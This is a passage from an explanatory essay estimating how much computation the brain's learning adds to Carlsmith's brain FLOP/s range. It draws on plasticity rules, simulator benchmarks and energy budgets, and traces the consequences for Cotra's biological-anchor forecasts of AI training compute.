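Storing the history does not remove all of the arithmetic, however. In e-prop, the correction for each training example is a sum over its time steps, so the program still has to process the stored values for every synapse that received a spike. It can skip a synapse only if no spike arrived during the training example, which lasts one to two seconds. If spikes arrived at random at the worked example's rate, about 72% of synapses would receive none in a given second, so skipping them would reduce the arithmetic by a factor of three or four, not 3,000. A program could save far more by stopping once the trace has faded, or by keeping running totals like A above.

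Time-step updating is still used because it suits hardware built for large, regular matrix operations. *SuperNeuroMAT* (2026) describes a simulator that applies STDP at every time step, and plasticity takes up most of its computation. The simulator's running time grows with the square of the number of neurons, although parallel execution makes it faster in practice than this scaling suggests. Quadratic growth is manageable in a small network, but a brain with 1e11 neurons has 1e22 pairs of neurons, about 30 million times the number of synapses in the worked example.

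Event-driven rules add overhead because programs usually store synapses by sending neuron, so when a receiving neuron fires, the program needs another way to find its incoming synapses. In GeNN, a simulator for graphics chips, STDP rules with a term triggered by the receiving neuron's spikes need an extra data structure for this. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) says that this overhead may make large models impractical when their connections also grow and disappear, but that newer methods don't need the extra structure.

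Overheads like this come mostly from moving data, which a FLOP count leaves out. Suppose each synapse stores 4 bytes for its weight, a trace and a rough time of its last spike. Reading these and writing them back moves 8 bytes for every 5 operations. A V100 can move about 9e11 bytes per second to and from its memory. In the time it takes to move 8 bytes, it could do nearly 900 operations, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Memory traffic also limits a static network with one-byte weights, but that network only reads one byte per synapse, so learning multiplies the traffic by eight in this example.

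Measurements with NEST point in the same direction. Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous benchmarking*, ran a network with STDP on the supercomputer JURECA-DC, with 90,000 neurons and 1e9 synapses on each node. Computing the exponential takes up a significant fraction of each STDP update, so they tried reading its values from a table instead. This cut the time spent delivering spikes, which includes the plasticity updates, by only about 5%. On the same benchmark, earlier changes to how NEST communicates spikes and coordinates its parallel threads had cut delivery time by 45% and total simulation time by 26%. (Looking up a table also takes memory traffic, so the 5% understates what the exponentials cost.)

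A slowdown measured on a simulator is weak evidence about FLOPs, because most of the extra time might be spent moving data, which Carlsmith excludes from his question.

### Routes to much higher numbers

The largest estimates for learning also count processes inside the cell, and usually assume frequent updates. Bhalla suggests that chemical processes carry out about 1e6 "computations per second" in each neuron, or 1e17 per second across 1e11 neurons. In the worked example, that is 1,000 for every spike through a synapse, ten times Carlsmith's ceiling. But a chemical "computation" is not a FLOP, and Bhalla also puts many of these processes on timescales of seconds. It is also unclear how many of them a program would need to reproduce. Richards suggests that the molecules at a synapse may serve mainly to keep one weight steady. If so, a computer can replace them with a stored number.

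Kording thinks that the brain learns by adjusting ion channels as well as synapses. To adjust a synapse usefully, the brain has to work out how much that synapse contributed to the neuron's firing. According to Kording, essentially the same calculation applies to each ion channel in the cell, so a brain that can work out how to adjust its synapses could do the same for its channels without extra computation. There are considerably more ion channels than synapses, and he says that neuroscientists rarely study changes in them because current techniques measure such changes very badly.

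The extra parameters may add to a computer's work even if they add nothing to the brain's, because the computer would have to store and adjust them. But a model need not treat every channel separately if it can represent many similar channels in a small piece of the neuron by their average. Kording guesses that each piece would be about ten micrometres long, which gives hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces per neuron. With 1,000 pieces per neuron and ten adjustable types of channel in each (a number chosen only for illustration), the brain would have 1e15 such parameters, about three times as many as it has synapses. Adjusting each parameter once a second with 5 operations would take 5e15 FLOP/s, while adjusting each every millisecond would take 5e18 FLOP/s, so the update rate again matters more than the number of parameters.

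Kording's high-end figure for the whole brain, 1e20 multiplications per second, comes from a separate calculation. He starts with 1e11 neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second, which gives 1e15 multiplications per second if each neuron does something trivial. He then multiplies by 1e5, in case each neuron is equivalent to a three-layer network that trains itself internally by backpropagation. This factor covers the computation that determines when a neuron fires as well as its learning, so 1e20 is not an estimate for plasticity alone. He also assumes a firing rate at least ten times as high as Carlsmith's. Applying the same factor to the worked example's 1e14 spikes per second gives 1e19 multiplications per second.

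David Dalrymple, a computer scientist whom Carlsmith consulted, has argued on X for about 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, in response to an estimate of about 1. He says his figure would be much lower if it covered only the use of existing skills, without learning and memory. He pictures roughly ten variables in each compartment of the cell that interact non-linearly and change about 100 times a second. He argues that even variables that change too slowly to affect the brain's immediate response can affect what it learns.

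In the worked example, 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second come to 3e17 FLOP/s, or 3,000 FLOPs per spike. Updating ten variables 100 times a second takes 1,000 updates, which leaves only one FLOP per update. If the variables interacted non-linearly, each update would need several FLOPs.

The argument for a figure near 1 is that most spikes probably just apply what the network has already learned, and the brain may need to change its weights only when something unexpected happens. If the full ten-variable calculation were necessary only 1% of the time, the average would fall to 3e15 FLOP/s, plus the computation needed to detect unexpected events. A program might also achieve the same learning with a much simpler procedure than the cell's chemistry. Choosing between these views would require knowing which of the variables affect a synapse's final weight, and Richards told Open Philanthropy in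 2019 that researchers could not yet track the states of synapses and their molecules precisely enough to find out.

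## Checking the learning budget and adding it to the brain total

The operation counts above come from proposed learning rules, and the brain may use a different one. Its energy use offers a check that does not depend on the rule. If learning took far more computation than passing on spikes, one might expect it to use a large share of the brain's energy too.

### How much energy is left for learning

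Lennie's 2003 energy budget for the neocortex assigns 28% to keeping neurons at their resting voltage, 13% to reversing the ion flows that spikes cause, and 13% to spiking itself. These add up to 54% for standard signalling. Carlsmith infers from this, "very naively" in his words, that learning adds less than a factor of two. Even if learning used all of the remaining 46%, it would use 0.85 times as much energy as signalling. The resting voltages of glia take another 10%, which lowers the limit to 0.67.

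A more recent breakdown leaves less energy that could go to learning. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* cites 15% of neurons' energy for resting voltages, 16% for spikes, 44% for synaptic transmission and 25% for housekeeping, which includes making proteins. If learning took all the housekeeping energy, it would use a third as much as signalling, the other three entries combined. But neither breakdown has an entry for learning, and some of the energy learning uses could be counted under signalling.

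Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, estimated the energy for plasticity directly by adding up the energy used by the molecular processes at a single synapse in the rat brain. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP. Each time a spike releases neurotransmitter, pumping out the ions that flow in takes about 140,000 ATP. A synapse in rat cortex releases neurotransmitter about once a second, so transmission takes 8.4 million ATP per minute at each synapse. The processes behind plasticity take 340,000 to 940,000 ATP per minute, or about 4% to 11% as much.

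Phosphorylation, in which the cell switches a protein on by attaching a phosphate group, accounts for more than 90% of the plasticity figure. Each attachment uses one ATP. Karbowski found almost no measured rates for stimulated proteins except one, whose reported rates range from 60 to 600 per minute, and he used 300 per minute for all of them. If every protein at the synapse were fully active all the time, plasticity would use nearly twice as much energy as transmission. He treats that as the limit on how wrong his estimate could be.

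*Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* supports this with a mathematical model in which plasticity uses at most 1% to 10% as much energy as electrical signalling in humans and macaques. Plasticity would use as much energy as signalling only if the random variation in synaptic weights were 20 times the average weight, which is physiologically implausible.

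Experiments on fruit flies are harder to fit with these low figures. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (Li and van Rossum, 2020) describes a study in which flies that formed a long-term memory before their food was taken away died about 20% sooner than untrained flies. In another experiment, flies doubled their sugar intake while forming such a memory. *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (Girard, Jiang and van Rossum, 2023) compared energy estimates based on behaviour with Karbowski's molecular figures. Even with 1,000 synapses changing for an hour, the molecular estimate was about a thousand times too low.

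They do not know whether the missing energy goes to the synapses, the wider network or the rest of the animal. They suggest teaching animals two associations instead of one. If the energy doubles, synapses are probably the main consumer. At the network level, the energy might go to replay, in which neurons repeat earlier patterns of firing. If so, replay adds little to a compute estimate, because the static network's budget already covers the spikes.

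Direct measurements at synapses would help, but few exist. *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (2026) still infers each synapse's energy budget from the statistics of its signals. *Lipid-fuelled synaptic plasticity*, a review, says that plasticity uses a lot of energy, but its list of energy-intensive processes includes ion pumping and the recycling of transmitter packets, which ordinary transmission also needs.

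### Energy is a poor guide to FLOPs

Carlsmith's inference has some intuitive appeal. As he says, it would be surprising if the part of a computer that did 99% of the information processing used less than half of the energy. But he also points out that a process can use very little energy and still take many FLOPs to model. Conversely, keeping neurons at their resting voltage takes 28% of the energy in Lennie's budget, but a program that stores the voltage needs no FLOPs to maintain it.

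Karbowski's figures show how loosely energy use is connected to computation. Plasticity uses about 6,000 to 16,000 ATP each time a spike releases transmitter. The simplest static model counts transmission, which uses 140,000 ATP, as 1 FLOP. At that rate, plasticity would need 0.04 to 0.11 FLOPs. At one FLOP per ATP, the rate Carlsmith uses to calculate an upper limit for the whole brain, it would need 6,000 to 16,000 FLOPs, far above his ceiling of 100.

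Work on energy-efficient learning gives a more concrete example. van Rossum and Pache (2024), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits and asked how much energy a brain would need to do the same. Since nobody knows what makes plasticity expensive, they used a deliberately simple model:

Energy = sum over all synapses and all training steps of |change in weight|^α

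If α is 1, energy depends on how far the weights move in total. As α approaches 0, every update takes the same energy, whatever its size, so total energy depends on the number of updates. The model leaves out the energy used for transmission and assumes that changing one synapse does not affect the energy needed to change another.

Reaching 95% accuracy took at least 1e8 updates. These would use a lot of energy if each were a lasting physical change, but they require very little arithmetic. At 5 FLOPs each, they total 5e8 FLOPs, which would take a millionth of a second at the worked example's learning budget of 5e14 FLOP/s.

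Ordinary backpropagation changes every synapse after every example, so the number of updates grows with the size of the network. Extrapolating to the 300 billion synapses of the macaque's primary visual cortex, van Rossum and Pache found that it would make about 100,000 times as many updates as necessary. They therefore tried several ways of changing fewer synapses, and these differ in how much computation they save:

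- If only a fixed part of the network can learn, the program can skip the learning calculation everywhere else. Energy then no longer depends on the size of the whole network.
- If only the synapses with the largest proposed changes are updated, the energy falls sharply when each update has a fixed cost. But the program first calculates a proposed change for every synapse in the layer, to find out which are largest, so most of the arithmetic remains.
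- If synapses first store changes in a cheap, temporary form and make them permanent only when they have built up, there are far fewer expensive updates. The program still has to calculate the temporary ones.

In a related method, the network skips examples from which it has little to learn. Pache and van Rossum (2023), in *Lazy learning*, report that it matches backpropagation's accuracy with about a tenth of the updates and much less computing time. A brain under pressure to save energy might use any of these methods, but only some would reduce the FLOPs needed to imitate it.

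The low energy figures are therefore mild evidence against a very large learning budget. They are consistent with Carlsmith's range, but he could not have used them to set its upper limit.

### Adding the terms

Carlsmith's learning budget has three levels:

- Under 1 FLOP per spike through synapse, if learning is slow enough for a program to update synapses rarely.
- 1 to 10 FLOPs, which covers Hebbian rules, short-term plasticity and gradient descent on top of a simple static model.
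- 100 FLOPs, which covers the upper estimate for Benna and Fusi's chain of variables, with some room to spare.

Multiplying this by 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second gives a range from under 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for learning. Transmission and firing decisions each have a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and he thinks other signalling mechanisms add nothing significant. Adding the three low ends gives about 3e13 FLOP/s, and adding the three high ends gives about 3e17.

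He still states the total as 1e13 to 1e17. In a note, he says that the ranges are "sufficiently made-up and arbitrary" that the strict sum would look misleadingly precise. A factor of three is small in a range that covers a factor of 10,000, but learning leaves the total unchanged partly because he rounds it.

Carlsmith says in a note that he began with a default of 1 FLOP per spike through synapse and observed that 10 to 100 times as much would cover the complications he had come across, rather than analysing the components independently and then combining them. This is why the ranges look so alike.

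If someone gives learning the same upper limit as transmission, learning can at most double the top of the total range. The match between the two ranges is therefore not evidence that learning and transmission need similar amounts of computation. That evidence has to come from the learning rules themselves. Most of the rules counted above fit under the limit, but a synapse that needs 5 operations every millisecond for 100 milliseconds after each spike does not, because it takes 500 operations per spike.

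Even a learning rule that fits the budget can account for most of the total. In the worked example, a Hebbian rule adds 5e14 FLOP/s to the 1e14 for passing spikes on, so learning makes up 83% of the 6e14 total. Including the simplest model of firing decisions, at 5e14, raises the total to 1.1e15 and lowers learning's share to 45%. Both totals are well inside Carlsmith's range, so learning can be the largest single item in the estimate without contradicting his conclusion that it does not push the estimate out of that range.

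### Whether the ceiling is padding

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* argued that Carlsmith's 100 FLOPs per spike is poorly justified because it relies mostly on one outlying expert and is really padding for various uncertainties. That figure is Carlsmith's ceiling for transmission, which rests on Sarpeshkar's estimate plus a margin that Carlsmith openly acknowledges.

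The same objection applies to learning. The chain model's loose upper estimate accounts for about 30 of the 100 FLOPs, so the budget is about three times that estimate.

Padding does little harm in an upper bound, which only has to be high enough. It does more harm when someone takes the middle of the range as a best guess. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1 and 100 FLOPs per spike is 10, so 1e14 spikes per second need 1e15 FLOP/s. Without the padding, at 1 FLOP per spike, they need only 1e14 FLOP/s. The commenter thought the difference hardly mattered in practice, because a single modern graphics chip can peak at more than 1e15 operations per second.

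### Where learning moves the probabilities

Carlsmith also estimates the minimum FLOP/s for a narrower class of models, which can do what the brain does and have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. The table shows his probability for each range of FLOP/s and how learning affects that range.

| FLOP/s needed | Probability | The part that learning plays |
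|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | about 15% | Learning must take very little, because it is slow or only doubles a tiny baseline |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | about 30% | There is room for a few FLOPs per spike if fewer than about 3e14 spikes arrive per second |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | about 30% | There is room for Sarpeshkar's estimate and for more complex learning rules |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | about 20% | Synapses may change every millisecond or faster in ways that a program cannot simplify |
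| Above 1e21 | about 5% | Learning is not a main reason; the brain may simply be very hard to reproduce with FLOPs |

He names learning as the process most likely to push the requirement above 1e13 FLOP/s. Short-term plasticity alone makes the lowest range hard to reach unless neurons spike less often than he assumes. He gives a 25% chance that the model needs more than 1e17 FLOP/s, and updating synapses at every time step is one of his two main reasons for the 1e17 to 1e21 range.

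These figures give a 45% chance that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith also thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities. The two claims are consistent because the second allows any design, including one that learns with much less computation than the brain uses.

### Running costs and training costs

Carlsmith wrote his report partly to inform forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, used brain estimates in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to predict the computation needed to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her central estimate for the brain is about 1e15 FLOP/s. She raises it tenfold, to 1e16, for the AI model to adjust for how sophisticated the designs of 2020 seemed.

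This number is the cost of running the model for one subjective second, the time in which it does about as much thinking as a person does in a second. For the group of estimates to which she gives the most weight, the cost of training is then:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the running cost, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. H is the horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience the model needs before it can tell how well it did. K × P^α is the number of such stretches it needs, which grows with P. (This α is unrelated to the one in the energy model.)

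If Carlsmith's figure includes an allowance for learning, Cotra might be counting learning twice, once in F and again in the computation for training. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about her report, describes the brain figure as "inferential computation", meaning the computation a system needs to use what it already knows. A trained model with fixed weights does not need long-term plasticity, so any allowance for it makes F too high as an estimate of the computation needed to run the model. The model may still need something like short-term plasticity to keep track of what has just happened.

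The weights have to change during training, but the formula multiplies F by the amount of experience and has no separate term for adjusting them. If F includes that work, the formula counts it correctly. If F covers only the forward pass, training would take about three times as much computation by the usual machine-learning count, unless K already allows for this.

The extra training compute comes from P, the number of parameters. Cotra assumes that P is about a thirtieth of F, so an allowance for learning also raises the estimated model size, and a bigger model needs more data. Suppose that α is 1, a value chosen only for illustration. With firing decisions included, removing learning from the worked example lowers the total from 1.1e15 to 6e14 FLOP/s, a factor of 1.8, and would lower the training estimate by a factor of 3.4. Without firing decisions, removing learning lowers the total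 from 6e14 to 1e14 FLOP/s, a factor of 6, and would lower the training estimate by a factor of 36.

This correction can only be approximate, because Cotra starts from a rounded total with no separate entry for learning. It is also small compared with her other uncertainties, since her median training estimates range from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP depending on the horizon length.

### The lifetime anchor

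Another of Cotra's anchors, the lifetime anchor, avoids the problem. It uses the total computation a brain performs while a person grows up as a guide to the computation needed for training. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her method, gives this period as birth to age 32, or about 1e9 seconds, so the total is the brain's FLOP/s times 1e9.

In this case the brain total should include the allowance for learning, because the anchor treats growing up as the training run and no later step adds the training computation again. The table applies the allowance to the worked example, leaving out firing decisions.

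| What the estimate includes | FLOP/s | FLOP over 1e9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Passing spikes on, without learning | 1e14 | 1e23 |
| The same, with 5 FLOPs per spike for learning | 6e14 | 6e23 |
| The same, with 100 FLOPs per spike for learning | 1e16 | 1e25 |
| The same, with 5 FLOPs per synapse every millisecond for learning | 1.5e18 | 1.5e27 |

A thousand V100s running at peak speed would need about 12 days for the first total, 69 days for the second and 475 years for the fourth. Leaving out learning would therefore make the anchor too low by a factor of six if the learning rule is simple, and by far more if synapses need constant updating. Even the right total would not guarantee that an AI system could learn as much from 32 years of experience as a person does.

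### More recent uses of the brain figure

Forecasters need a brain anchor less now than they did in 2020. Cotra's examples of useful AI at the time included code-completion programs with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so she had little to extrapolate from. In 2025 and 2026, forecasters could directly measure the training costs and abilities of far more capable systems.

Other work, such as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), still uses Carlsmith's total for the brain and so includes whatever allowance for learning that total contains.

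Estimates for brain emulation, which copies the brain's workings and not just its abilities, can be much higher. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three from a 2008 report by Sandberg and Bostrom: 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 1e22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 1e25 for one that includes their chemistry. But a higher total does not mean that an emulation can learn. Even the 2025 hardware estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues leave out long-term plasticity.
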